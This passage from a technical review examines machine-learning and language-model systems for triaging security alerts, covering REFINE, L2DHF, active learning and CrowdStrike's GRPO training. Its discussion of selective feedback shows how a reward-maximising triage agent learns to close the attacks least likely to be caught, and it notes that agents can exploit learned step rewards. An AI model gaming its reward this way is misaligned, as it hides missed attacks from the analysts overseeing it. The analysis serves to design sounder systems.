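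If all 12 answered every case, they made about 60 correct decisions and gave about 28 correct explanations. At least 32 correct decisions therefore came with a wrong or imprecise reason. In one case, the alarms came from a scheduled vulnerability scan. An analyst might have dismissed them because the traffic came from inside the network, rather than because it came from the company's own scanner. The decision would be right, but a program that learned that reason would also ignore an attacker who had taken over an internal machine.

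Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts. The same weighting may not work for analysts' explanations, since Moosmann and colleagues found that neither expertise nor self-confidence reflected how accurate those explanations were.

### From past decisions to a written procedure

*REFINE*, developed mainly at the Chinese internet company Baidu, turns analysts' decisions into instructions for a language-model agent. The instructions, called a skill, are a document that sets out principles, triage steps, lessons and edge cases. The procedure for writing it has four steps:

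1. A language model reads 100 past alerts of one type, with the analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate, and drafts the skill.
2. The agent triages small batches of these alerts. The batches favour missed threats, then false positives.
3. A language model reviews the agent's reasoning and revises the skill, for up to three rounds per batch. The program discards any batch whose revisions never reach full recall on it, and tests the other results on all 100 alerts.
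4. The program selects the most accurate skill that escalates every alert the analysts escalated. If none does, all alerts go to people.

The researchers tested the result on 150 later alerts of each type. The table compares it with the same agent without a skill, and the figures are averages over three runs. The counts and percentages are calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Alert type | Threats in test | Threats closed: no skill | Threats closed: REFINE | Harmless alerts closed: no skill | Harmless alerts closed: REFINE |
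|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 1.5 | 0 | 11% | 34% |
| Suspicious processes | 60 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 68% | 76% |
| Credential theft | 19 | 3.3 | 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Command and control | 5 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 98% |

The gain is clear for phishing. For suspicious processes, a skill that had perfect recall on the 100 past alerts closed almost a fifth of the later threats. The command-and-control result is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that misses a quarter of such threats would still catch all five about 24% of the time.

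The recall requirement seems to help. Two other methods revised instructions from the same decisions but aimed only for accuracy, and learning from feedback made their agents miss more threats. On alerts about suspicious processes, these agents wrongly closed about 25 and 31 of the 60 threats, compared with 14 for the agent with no skill.

On credential theft, REFINE's accuracy fell from 91% on the past alerts to 54% on the later ones, largely because of unfamiliar software. The skill closed 87.5% of harmless alerts about programs it had seen before and 47.4% of those about new ones. It sent the rest to analysts, which wasted their time but didn't hide an attack.

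Full recall here means escalating every alert that the analysts escalated. *REFINE* treats their decisions as the organisation's standard, not as the truth, so if they dismissed a real attack, the skill learns to dismiss similar ones. The decisions also come without reasons, so the language model has to guess why analysts escalated one alert and dismissed another like it. These guesses are written in a document of a few thousand words, unlike a classifier's weights, so an experienced analyst can correct them.

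### When nobody checks the closed alerts

Once a system closes alerts itself, it receives feedback only on the alerts that someone examines, so all these methods are subject to the selective labels problem. This partial feedback also changes which policy earns the most reward.

Suppose that closing an alert earns c for the time it saves, and escalating it earns 0. The alert is a real attack with probability p. If the agent closes a real attack, the SOC discovers the miss with probability d, and the agent then loses L. On average, closing earns

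c − p·d·L

so an agent that maximises its reward escalates only when

p > c / (d·L)

With c = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1% if the SOC discovers every miss. The threshold rises to 10% if the SOC discovers one miss in ten, and to 100% if it discovers one in a hundred, in which case the agent does best by closing every alert.

In the earlier example, an agent sorted 10,000 daily alerts into four groups, in which 50%, 10%, 2% and 0.02% of alerts were real attacks. With the same c and L, selective feedback has this effect:

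| Chance of discovering a miss | Threshold | Groups escalated | Attacks missed | Misses discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | A, B, C | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5% | A, B | 10 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 20% | A | 30 | 1.5 |

The agent misses 15 times as many attacks in the last row as in the first, but the number of known misses falls slightly, so a manager who tracked only known misses would think the system was improving.

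Supervised retraining has the same problem if engineers label every closed alert benign until someone proves otherwise. Closing a group of alerts can then produce labels that justify keeping it closed. While analysts examine group C, for example, they record 2% of its alerts as real, so a classifier with a 1% threshold keeps escalating them. If the system starts closing the group and the SOC discovers only a tenth of the misses, the recorded rate falls to 0.2%, which is below the threshold, so the group stays closed.

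AACT's running counts could cause a similar problem. If analysts have handled no alerts of some type recently, the system sets that type's investigation rate to 0, the same value as for a type they always dismiss. The closures that Sophos sends to analysts help prevent this, and so do inputs such as the time since the type last appeared.

If the SOC knows d, it can divide each penalty by d, which restores the threshold to c/L. But with d at 0.05, the penalty for each discovered miss would be 2,000, and a few chance discoveries would dominate the training. The value of d also differs between types of attack. Victims notice ransomware because it locks their files, while quiet data theft may never be discovered. If the SOC discovers half of the missed ransomware attacks and 1% of the missed thefts, the threshold is 2% for ransomware and 100% for theft. The agent therefore learns to ignore the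 attacks that are least likely to be discovered later, unless random audits of closed alerts supply the missing labels.

### Analysts who disagree

Even a complete set of labels depends on which analyst provided them. Ghifiardi and Rachman asked three analysts to judge the same 2,000 alerts without seeing the models' scores or the recorded verdicts. The analysts escalated 62.2%, 17.2% and 24.2% of the alerts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged −0.021, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their recall against the recorded verdicts was 0.999, 0.048 and 0.251.

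The analyst with the lowest recall did worse than chance, escalating about 29% of the harmless alerts and only 5% of the threats. Random error can't explain this. The analyst may have applied a different standard, or the review sheets may have lacked something the original analysts saw.

The review sessions lasted about 45 minutes, or 1.4 seconds per alert, so the analysts must have judged many alerts in bulk. A disagreement about a single alert type could then have changed hundreds of labels. The result shows that labels can vary widely between analysts at one SOC, but the analysts might agree more if they investigated each alert properly.

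On alerts the models selected, agreement between analysts (kappa) was 0.588 for one pair and 0.422 for another. Ghifiardi and Rachman conclude that well-ranked queues help analysts agree. However, one analyst in both pairs never judged the 2,000 unranked alerts, so the difference in agreement between ranked and unranked alerts may come from the analysts rather than the ranking.

When attacks are rare, even a low error rate among analysts can make most "malicious" labels wrong. Suppose that analysts examine all 10,000 alerts in the example, 50 of them real, and get 2% wrong. They label 49 real attacks and 199 harmless alerts as malicious, so 80% of the "malicious" labels are wrong. A second opinion on those 248 alerts would remove most of the errors with little work, whereas checking all the "benign" labels would mean re-examining thousands of alerts to find one missed attack.

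### Labels that arrive late

At Sophos, triage takes 1 to 16 minutes for most alerts, but the final label can take much longer. Alerts outside an investigation get a "benign" label at once, while those in an investigation usually get a label only after the customer has dealt with the incident. Recent data therefore contain too many benign labels.

Suppose 100 alerts of one type arrive today, and analysts dismiss 60 and start investigating 40. By evening, only the 60 dismissed alerts have labels, so the share of labelled alerts that are malicious is 0%, even though some of the other 40 may turn out to be malicious. AACT reduces this problem by also counting the share of alerts that analysts investigate, which is already 40%.

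Missed attacks can take months to discover. If a program treats an alert as correctly closed when nobody has complained after 30 days, later discoveries never reach the agent. If half of all misses are eventually discovered, but only a fifth of those within 30 days, d is 0.1 and the threshold is ten times too high. Waiting longer raises d, but the agent then trains on older attacks.

A late penalty also has to be applied to the decision that caused it. If an agent treats the alert stream as one long sequence, with a discount factor of 0.99, it gives almost no weight to a penalty that arrives 1,000 alerts later. The program should store each closed alert and, if analysts later find that it was a real attack, apply the penalty to the decision to close it.

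### Labels that echo the machine

An analyst's label may partly repeat what a tool displayed. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, past verdicts may have shaped the SIEM's alert category, the field with an AUC of 0.995. They checked that a fixed rule converts the category into a number, so that step was not trained on the verdicts. They recommend auditing the SIEM's own rules.

The influence could at least as plausibly run the other way, with analysts seeing the category and following it. Verdicts that match the category almost perfectly are hard to reconcile with three analysts who barely agreed with one another. One explanation is that the verdicts came largely from the category, or from bulk rules based on it. A model trained on such labels can score very well by reproducing the SIEM's categories, and it will learn the SIEM's mistakes as if analysts had confirmed them.

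A triage system can create the same problem with its own suggestions. In Domingues's trial, tickets displayed the predicted priority and category before analysts chose the final values. The analysts disagreed with more than half of the predicted priorities, but they might check less if the system were more accurate. If it makes 100 mistakes and analysts accept 60 of them without checking, the agent is rewarded for those 60 mistakes.

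Singh and colleagues saw a rule-based version of this in simulation. Their artificial analysts switched to the classification based on ContextBuddy's evidence whenever that classification had higher confidence. Switching helped overall but reversed about 15 correct decisions. In the study with people, ContextBuddy displayed evidence for and against each class without recommending one, partly to discourage participants from simply accepting its answer.

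AACT removes its own closures from the training data, but it still influences analysts. It displays a threat score from 0 to 10 beside each alert, and the analysts' decisions then update the running counts and train the next model. The score could also affect the 1.36% false-negative rate. If analysts saw a low score on the sampled closures, they may have been quicker to confirm that the closures were correct. A SOC can avoid this by hiding the score, the suggested verdict and the tool's severity label on a sample of alerts until the analyst has recorded a decision.

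## Learning when to ask an analyst

A triage system that learns from analysts' answers can also choose which alerts to show them. It can defer an alert to an analyst because its own verdict may be wrong, or use active learning to select the alert whose label will improve its model the most.

Suppose an analyst has time to review one more alert. One candidate is a one-off from a machine about to be retired, and the classifier has a 45% chance of being wrong about it. The other comes from a new detection rule that will fire 300 times this month, and the classifier has a 20% chance of being wrong about it. A deferral system would send the analyst the one-off because the classifier is more likely to get it wrong, while an active-learning system would send the alert from the new rule because the analyst's answer also helps with the other 299.

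The simplest deferral rule is a fixed confidence threshold. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule as a baseline. Four classifiers vote on an alert's priority, and the alert goes to an analyst unless at least three agree. The rule never changes, so it keeps sending analysts the same kinds of alert however often they confirm the classifiers' answer. It also can't catch mistakes the classifiers agree on.

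In the usual form of learning to defer, a second model learns from past cases when to hand over a decision, then stays fixed. Jalalvand and colleagues' system, L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback), keeps updating that model from analysts' answers. Their baseline, also called "learning to defer", is only the voting rule, so the study doesn't compare L2DHF with a trained deferral model.

### How L2DHF handles an alert

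L2DHF assigns each alert one of five priorities: critical, high, medium, low or normal, where normal means harmless. Every hour it goes through these steps:

1. Four classifiers give each new alert a priority.
2. The system looks for the alert in a store of alerts that an analyst has already checked. If it finds a match, the stored priority replaces the classifiers' answer and the alert goes no further.
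3. The system sorts the remaining alerts by the classifiers' priority and passes them to a deep Q-learning agent one at a time.
4. The agent accepts the classifiers' priority or defers the alert to the analyst.
5. The analyst confirms or corrects the priority of each deferred alert, and the answer goes into the store.
6. The agent receives a reward that depends on the answer and updates its estimates of what accepting and deferring are worth.

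The agent's input for each alert consists mostly of comparisons with stored alerts. If a feature's value occurs only among stored critical alerts, the agent receives a 4, the code for critical. If the value occurs in several categories or in none, it receives a 10, for unknown. The input also includes the classifiers' priority and the category whose stored alerts are closest to the new one on average.

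At the start, 75% of the agent's choices are random, so that it can learn which alerts are worth deferring. That share falls to about 7% by the end of the experiment. When the analyst's time for the hour runs out, the alerts the agent hasn't reached keep the priorities the classifiers assigned.

### The thresholds implied by the reward

The agent earns 1 point for deferring an alert whose priority the classifiers got wrong, plus a bonus of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 that rises with the alert's true priority. It loses 5 points for deferring an alert the classifiers got right. It always gets 0 for accepting an alert.

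If the chance of an error is q and a useful deferral earns R, deferring earns qR − 5(1 − q) on average. This is positive when

q > 5 / (5 + R)

The table gives this threshold for each priority, along with the time that Jalalvand and colleagues assume an analyst needs.

| True priority | Reward for a useful deferral | Defer when the chance of error exceeds | Analyst minutes | Reward per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
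| Critical | 9 | 36% | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| High | 7 | 42% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 5 | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| Low | 3 | 63% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Normal | 1 | 83% | 1 | 1.0 |

These thresholds cover only the immediate reward, but the agent also counts later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.70.

Even the lowest threshold is high for a security system. Suppose the classifiers have labelled a group of alerts normal, but 30% of them are critical attacks. Deferring one earns an average reward of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.8, so the best one-step choice is to accept the normal label for all of them. A SOC that considers a missed attack ten times as bad as a wasted investigation would defer any alert with more than a 9% chance of being an attack.

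The agent receives no direct penalty for accepting a wrong label, but if the alert is critical, it misses the 9 points it would have received for deferring. Only the difference between the two rewards affects its decision, so this works like a 9-point penalty. Rewarding deferral has the advantage that the system needs feedback only for alerts an analyst has seen. Undiscovered misses therefore can't make accepting look better than it is, whereas they can when a system is rewarded for each alert it closes.

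The drawback is that the total reward does not reflect missed attacks. An agent that accepts everything scores 0, whether the classifiers made no mistakes or thousands.

The reward also doesn't account for the analyst's time. When time is short, the last column of the table matters more than the reward for a single deferral, and by that measure a medium alert is worth more than a critical one. The agent isn't told how many minutes remain, so it can't learn to save them for a more serious alert. Sorting the alerts by priority partly makes up for this, but only when the classifiers assign the right priorities.

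### Twelve simulated weeks

Jalalvand and colleagues tested L2DHF on UNSW-NB15 and on CICIDS2017, another public dataset of labelled network traffic. They treated each record as an alert. About 400 alerts arrived every hour for 12 weeks (2,016 hours), and one simulated analyst spent 48 minutes of each hour reviewing them. The analyst's answers were always right because they were taken from the datasets' labels.

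The table shows the share of alerts at each true priority that ended up with that priority. The last column averages the shares for alerts the agent processed and alerts it didn't reach, weighted by the number of alerts in each group.

| Dataset and priority | Classifiers alone | Voting rule | L2DHF, processed alerts | L2DHF, all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, critical | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
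| UNSW-NB15, high | 0.918 | 0.945 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| UNSW-NB15, medium | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| CICIDS2017, critical | 0.624 | 0.605 | 1.000 | 0.861 |
| CICIDS2017, high | 0.932 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| CICIDS2017, medium | 0.718 | 0.751 | 0.994 | 0.810 |
| CICIDS2017, normal | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.967 |

On CICIDS2017, the voting rule did not improve results on critical alerts, even when the analyst was always right. The classifiers must have agreed on most of their mistakes, and a learned policy could do better in those cases.

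L2DHF's perfect score on critical alerts covers only 348 of the 553 critical alerts in that test. The other 205 (37%) went unprocessed. Jalalvand and colleagues assign these the classifiers' average accuracy of 0.624, which gives an accuracy of about 0.86 across all 553.

Even 0.86 may be too high. The classifiers got about 345 of the 553 critical alerts right, and in Jalalvand and colleagues' comparison, every critical alert the classifiers got wrong was labelled normal. Sorting by priority sends such alerts to the back of the queue, and the agent got through only about a tenth of the alerts each hour. The 348 critical alerts it processed may be nearly the same ones that the classifiers already had right. If so, the analyst corrected almost none of the classifiers' mistakes on critical alerts, and overall accuracy stayed near 0.63. Knowing how many of the 348 began with the wrong priority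 would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it.

The claim that L2DHF cut false positives by 52% on CICIDS2017 is unsound because it compares counts from different mixes of alerts. L2DHF produced 992 false positives from the 20,853 normal alerts it processed, a rate of 4.8%. The classifiers produced 2,068, but their false-positive rate was lower, at 3.2%. Their count matches what they would produce on a random tenth of all the alerts, which would contain about three times as many normal alerts as L2DHF processed.

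The evidence from UNSW-NB15 is better. The agent reached 99.7% of critical alerts, and only 197 of them kept a wrong priority, compared with 1,154 under the voting rule. But the classifiers had already separated harmless traffic from attacks perfectly, so the agent only had to sort attacks by severity. We can therefore learn little from this result about false alarms or attacks misclassified as harmless traffic.

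The voting rule also sent the analyst far fewer alerts on this dataset, so L2DHF had more human help. Jalalvand and colleagues didn't test a stricter rule that accepts a priority only when all four classifiers agree. Such a rule would have used more of the analyst's time and might have closed part of the gap.

### Did the agent learn to ask less?

On UNSW-NB15, deferrals fell 37%, from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. Some of that drop came from scheduling fewer random choices over time, since an agent that chooses at random defers half the time. The rest suggests that the agent learned which alerts it could accept.

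The agent still deferred to analysts much more often than its reward justifies. The classifiers made about 2.8 errors an hour on this dataset, while the agent deferred an average of 14 alerts an hour. At most one deferral in five could have corrected an error, well below even the 36% threshold for critical alerts, so an agent that never deferred would have earned more reward.

Random choices explain part of this excess, and the discounted future reward may explain more. The policy that improved accuracy asked more often than the one-step thresholds allow, so training the agent to follow its reward more closely could make the system less accurate. A larger reward for correcting serious errors would fit the results better.

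On CICIDS2017, L2DHF deferred 13 alerts an hour to the analyst, and the voting rule deferred 16. Jalalvand and colleagues count L2DHF's lower number as a lighter workload, but the analyst was just as busy as under the voting rule and spent longer on each alert. L2DHF also left about 363 alerts an hour unprocessed because the analyst had no time left.

### Asking for the most informative answer

Jalalvand and colleagues cite AlertPro, a 2024 system by Wang and colleagues, as the only use of reinforcement learning from human feedback to prioritise alerts before L2DHF. In AlertPro, an unsupervised model ranks the alerts, and an agent picks likely high-risk ones for an analyst to check. This is active learning with a learned rule for choosing which alerts to check. AlertPro has no separate step for passing uncertain verdicts to the analyst. Its analyst was also simulated from the correct labels.

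Kim and Dán (2022), in *An Active Learning Approach to Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness*, calculate which questions to ask an analyst. They aim to estimate accurately how far an attacker has got, rather than to judge every alert correctly. Their program starts from an attack graph, a map of which break-ins make which others possible. It keeps a probability for each stage of the attack and updates it after every new alert and every answer from an analyst.

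One of the two policies, called Bayes, selects the most ambiguous alert. For each alert, it divides the probability that an attack would have raised it, given everything known so far, by the probability of a false alarm. A ratio near 1 means that the two explanations are about equally likely, so the analyst's answer will be informative. The other policy, MaxEntropy, takes much more computation. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, to estimate which answer would reduce the uncertainty most.

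In a small example from *Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness* (Kim and Dán, 2025), two alerts have ratios of 0.53 and 1.13, so Bayes picks the second. A fixed rule that always investigates the alert type with the fewest false alarms would pick the first, which gives less information about the attack.

In the 2022 simulations, which had about four false alerts per time step, two investigations per step were enough for either policy to match a SOC that investigated every alert. The fixed rule needed five, or six when analysts made mistakes 5% of the time.

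However, these policies had a large advantage because the program knew the attack graph and the exact probabilities that the simulation used to generate attacks and alerts. A real SOC would have to estimate hundreds of these probabilities, and Kim and Dán leave the effect of bad estimates to future work. L2DHF needs no attack graph, only labelled data to train its classifiers and an analyst to answer its queries.

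*Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning* (Kim, Dán and Zhu, 2024) uses the same approach to shorten the time until a SOC confirms an attack. Its policies can also return to older alerts when new evidence makes them relevant. In simulation, they cut detection time by up to 79% compared with a fixed order of priority.

*Network IDS alert classification with active learning techniques* (2024) notes that research on classifying network alerts had paid little attention to active learning. Field evidence for triage methods in general is scarce. The 2026 survey by Ndichu and colleagues covers 87 core studies, including L2DHF, and only a small subset of them have evidence from production systems or working SOCs.

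### Analysts who make mistakes

Experiments with a simulated analyst who is never wrong leave out the main risk of learning from an analyst's answers, which is that some of them are wrong. Kim and Dán measured this risk in 2025 by adding a reinforcement learning agent to their comparison and having the simulated analyst give the wrong answer 5% of the time. In the table, a score of 0% means the picture of the attack was no better than with no investigation, and 100% means it was as good as if every alert had been investigated.

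| Policy | Analyst always right | Analyst wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 90% | 89% |
| MaxEntropy | 93% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 66% |
| Fewest false alarms | 60% | 44% |
| Random choice | 59% | 35% |

The learned policy lost 26 points and Bayes lost about one. Kim and Dán suggest that wrong answers made the rewards noisier and prevented training from finding a good policy. Results vary a lot between experiments, so small differences in the table mean little. In the 2022 paper, random choice scored 92% with a perfect analyst, and MaxEntropy did better with 10% errors than with 5%. But the learned policy's 26-point drop is large enough to suggest that L2DHF would do worse with real analysts.

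In L2DHF, the most harmful mistake an analyst can make is to approve a wrong priority. The agent then loses 5 points for a deferral that should have earned up to 9. If analysts correct only a share a of the classifiers' mistakes on critical alerts, the threshold for deferring rises from 0.36 to 0.36/a. The agent should then defer only when the chance of error is above 45% if a is 0.8, or above 71% if a is 0.5. If analysts correct fewer than 36% of the mistakes, the agent should never defer. It would therefore learn not to ask about the attacks that analysts find hardest to recognise.

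If an analyst marks an attack as normal, the mistake stays in the store. Every later alert that matches it gets the same priority, and neither the agent nor an analyst reviews it. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having several analysts review an alert before it enters the store, or having experts audit the entries.

If the analysts' error rate is known, a program can use it to decide how much weight to give their answers. Suppose an alert has an even chance of being a real attack, and the analyst says it is real. If the analyst is wrong 5% of the time, the probability rises to 95%. If the analyst is wrong 20% of the time, it rises only to 80%, and a second opinion may be worth the time.

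This correction has limits, as Kim and colleagues found when they simulated a stealthy attacker who set off few alerts. When the analyst made no errors, their best policy detected the attack within 20 time steps (6 hours 40 minutes) in 70% of cases. That share fell to 42% when the analyst's error rate was 20%, and to zero when it was 40%.

Under one way of weighting the analysts' answers, random choice and the Bayes policy both took longer to detect the stealthy attacker at a 40% error rate than a system with no analyst. Kim and colleagues explain that analysts kept confirming false alerts, so the system had to demand more evidence before declaring an attack. When the researchers modified random choice to re-check each confirmed alert twice, the delay fell, but only to that of the system with no analyst.

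### Fatigue and disagreement

Ndichu and colleagues define the effect of fatigue as the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. If accuracy falls from 95% in the first hour to 85% in the eighth, the drop is 10 percentage points and the error rate has tripled. Answers given late in that shift are less reliable, both as verdicts and as training signals. L2DHF can't take this into account because its agent's input doesn't include how long the analyst has been working, and its analyst was simulated around the clock for 12 weeks with no fatigue.

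A SOC could add the hour of the shift to the agent's input and hold difficult, less urgent alerts until a fresh analyst arrives. It could also give less weight to answers from late in a shift. Either change requires measuring how analysts' accuracy declines over a shift at that SOC, for example by mixing alerts with known answers into the queue.

Differences in skill can be useful if the system knows about them. Kim and Dán simulated two analysts whose error rates added up to 30%. The picture of the attack was most accurate when the rates were 0% and 30%, rather than 15% each. Their policies give the most informative alert to the more accurate analyst. In a real SOC, the same rule would send the hardest alerts to the best analyst all day, which might wear them out.

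Disagreement among analysts causes a different problem, because the agent can't distinguish it from classifier error. Suppose the classifiers rate an alert medium, half the analysts agree, and the other half call it critical. Deferring such alerts earns 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 points on average, so the agent will keep deferring them. More answers won't resolve the disagreement if the analysts are applying different standards. The store keeps only the first answer, so the priority of every matching alert depends on which analyst was on duty.

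Asking several analysts helps only if their mistakes are independent. In that case, three analysts who are each wrong 20% of the time reach a wrong majority verdict about 10% of the time, but asking them uses three times as much analyst time. If all three lack the same log, they will probably make the same mistake, and the SOC would do better to spend the time finding the log.

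## Rewarding language models for verdicts and investigation steps

The L2DHF agent received each alert as a row of codes and could only accept the classifiers' priority or defer. A language model can read the command line behind an alert, a colleague's note and the result of a log search together, despite their different formats. It can also write the next log query and explain its verdict in sentences an analyst can check.

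A designer can therefore reward the steps of an investigation as well as the verdict. An outcome reward depends only on how the investigation ends, while a step reward (also called a process reward) scores each query or piece of reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off. Outcome rewards are hard to cheat if the final check is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Step rewards give the agent a signal more often, but they usually come from another learned model, which may be biased and which the agent can learn to exploit.

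Two triage systems from 2026 differ in what they reward. The security company CrowdStrike rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, while *I2C-GRPO* rewards a model for its choice of next step and not for its verdict.

### Four stages of training at CrowdStrike

*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan et al., 2026) describes how CrowdStrike trained a language model to classify alerts from Windows computers as malicious or benign. Each alert lists the program that triggered it, the two programs above it in the launch chain, their command lines, how common the file is and which attack technique the activity resembles. Some alerts also include a note from CrowdStrike's threat hunters, so the model's input sometimes contains a human assessment.

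In one test case, an alert reported process injection, a way of hiding code inside another program. The model correctly classified the alert as benign. Its reasoning was that Windows had launched PowerPoint through its normal mechanism for embedded documents and that the file was common everywhere.

Analysts at a large SOC had labelled every alert. The training set contained 388,336 alerts from eight weeks, the validation set 59,162 from the next two weeks, and the test set 42,686 from the week after that. Splitting by date is a fairer test than splitting randomly, which would put near-copies of the same alert in both the training and test sets.

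The base model was Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model from NVIDIA with 30 billion parameters. Its training had four stages:

1. **Prompt search.** A larger model reads the triage model's mistakes and rewrites its instructions, over and over. This raised validation accuracy from 62.0% with handwritten instructions to 72.0%.
2. **Self-training.** The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict for each alert, then trains on the answers whose verdict was right. For alerts it got wrong, the original model receives the correct label and writes an analysis that leads to it. A judge model discards analyses that give away this hint. Accuracy rose to 81.7%.
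3. **GRPO.** The model makes 16 attempts at each alert. An attempt earns 1 if the verdict is right and the response has the required format, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy rose to 87.7%.
4. **Confidence model.** A second copy of the base model learns to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate the probability that the verdict is right.

In the third stage, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average of the other 15. If 12 of the 16 verdicts are right, each right one scores 0.27 above that average (1 − 11/15) and each wrong one scores 0.8 below it (0 − 12/15). By the end of training, all 16 verdicts were right for about three-quarters of the alerts, so the model could learn nothing more from those alerts.

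The 87.7% is probably a little high, because the researchers checked accuracy every 50 steps on a sample of 512 alerts and kept the best of 160 checkpoints. They report a gap between validation and test accuracy elsewhere, which implies about 87.0%.

On the test week, the finished system got 82.6% of verdicts right. The table shows what each stage contributed. Every system in the table includes a confidence model, and recall counts only high-confidence verdicts.

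| Training | Accuracy | Benign recall | Malicious recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search only | 66.1% | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| Prompt search and self-training | 76.0% | 52.2% | 44.1% |
| Prompt search and GRPO | 81.7% | 61.6% | 44.8% |
| All stages | 82.6% | 64.8% | 53.0% |

GRPO produced most of the improvement. Skipping self-training lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it also lowered malicious recall by eight points. The two GRPO runs used different learning rates, so the comparison isn't exact.

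Larger models without this training did no better than the small one. On 1,000 of the test alerts, Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer a leading model, got 66.6% right, and only 54.1% of its "benign" verdicts were correct. By contrast, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of 100 alerts from one public dataset and 97% of 35 from another. The public alerts may be easier. Another likely reason is that CrowdStrike's labels reflect what one SOC considers malicious, which a model can learn only from that SOC's examples.

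### Equal penalties in training, unequal thresholds afterwards

The GRPO reward is 0 both for closing an attack and for flagging a harmless alert. The threshold formula for payoffs then gives 0.5, so "benign" is the verdict with the highest expected reward for an alert with a 45% chance of being an attack.

False alarms and missed attacks are treated differently only after training. Analysts told the researchers that they would accept automatic closure if 98% of the "benign" verdicts were right, and automatic prioritisation if 99% of the "malicious" verdicts were right. They were stricter about wrongly prioritising an alert than about wrongly closing one, though a wrong closure usually does more harm.

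To set the threshold for closing alerts, Khanna and colleagues sorted the "benign" verdicts in the validation set from most to least confident, then moved down the list as long as at least 98% of the verdicts so far were right. An average like this can hide poor closures near the cut-off. If 900 closed alerts each have a 1% chance of being malicious and the last 100 each have an 11% chance, 20 of the 1,000 are malicious and the group meets the target. But a SOC that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false positive should escalate any alert with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being malicious, which includes those last 100.

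The thresholds require a confidence score that separates good verdicts from doubtful ones. A classifier that outputs only a label can use the label's probability as this score, but a reasoning model can't, because once it has written "the detection is malicious", it will almost certainly output the label "malicious", whether or not that is right. Scores from an untrained confidence model clustered around 0.73, so no threshold could isolate a group of alerts with 98% precision, and high-confidence recall was zero.

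There is a mathematical reason to keep the penalties equal during GRPO. Many versions of the algorithm take the difference between each attempt's reward and the group average, then divide it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All attempts in a group concern the same alert, so two possible verdicts produce only two possible rewards, and the division cancels the size of the gap between them. If one of eight attempts closes a real attack, it scores −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Raising the penalty for missed attacks tenfold would therefore have almost no effect on training. The size of the penalty matters only if the algorithm skips the division or a group contains at least three different rewards.

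*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested unequal rewards in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A 4-billion-parameter language model could close an alert, send it for review or label it malicious.

| | Close | Review | Call malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | −1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Harmless | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |

For an alert with probability p of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to review. Closing is therefore the best choice whenever p is below 0.4, a threshold that is far too lenient for most SOCs.

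After one pass of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had never seen. All six GRPO runs from that starting point raised this rate, to between 43% and 86%, while a second supervised pass cut it to 13%. Two of the GRPO runs used a penalty of 5 for closing an attack, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. Compared with otherwise identical runs, wrongful closures fell from 57% to 43% in one case and rose from 68% to 70% in the other. Canale attributes part of this weak effect to the cancellation.

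These results suggest a problem with this reward, but they don't show that GRPO fails in general. At most 39 of the 320 groups in a run produced any learning signal, and 56 of the 83 test alerts involved a single attack type. The models also output a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, because every supervised example used that number. This supports CrowdStrike's decision to train a separate confidence model.

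### Lower precision in the test week

Khanna and colleagues compared their system with the same base model trained to output a label without any reasoning. At the high-confidence threshold, the reasoning system closed 64.8% of benign test alerts, compared with 21.8% for the direct-label model. However, the two systems also differed in precision, which in the table means the share of "benign" verdicts that were right.

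| System and confidence tier | Benign precision | Benign recall | Malicious alerts per 1,000 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct label, high | 98.3% | 21.8% | 17 |
| Reasoning, high | 90.8% | 64.8% | 92 |
| Direct label, medium | 89.2% | 75.6% | 108 |
| Reasoning, medium | 87.2% | 74.0% | 128 |

The reasoning system met the 98% target in the validation weeks, when 20 of every 1,000 closed alerts were malicious. In the test week that number rose to 92, and only the direct-label model met the target. CrowdStrike's summary of the research, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, nevertheless labels the test results with the target figure, "98% FP precision" (FP means a benign verdict), and describes the gain as coming "at the same high precision".

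Most of the gain in benign recall came from accepting more errors. If a SOC used the direct-label model to close every alert in its high tier and a random 80% of the additional alerts in its medium tier, it would close 64.8% of benign alerts, the same share as the reasoning system, with a precision of about 89.8%. The reasoning system's precision of 90.8% is one point higher, and choosing the most confident of the additional alerts might remove that advantage. In the medium tier, the direct-label model had higher precision and recall than the reasoning system.

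The results for untrained models imply that about 39% of the test alerts were benign. On that basis, the reasoning system correctly closed about 7,200 more benign alerts that week than the direct-label model did, but it also wrongly closed about 1,030 more malicious ones, so one in eight of the additional closures was wrong. One attack can raise many alerts, so this doesn't mean 1,030 missed attacks, but it is far more wrong closures than the analysts had said they would accept.

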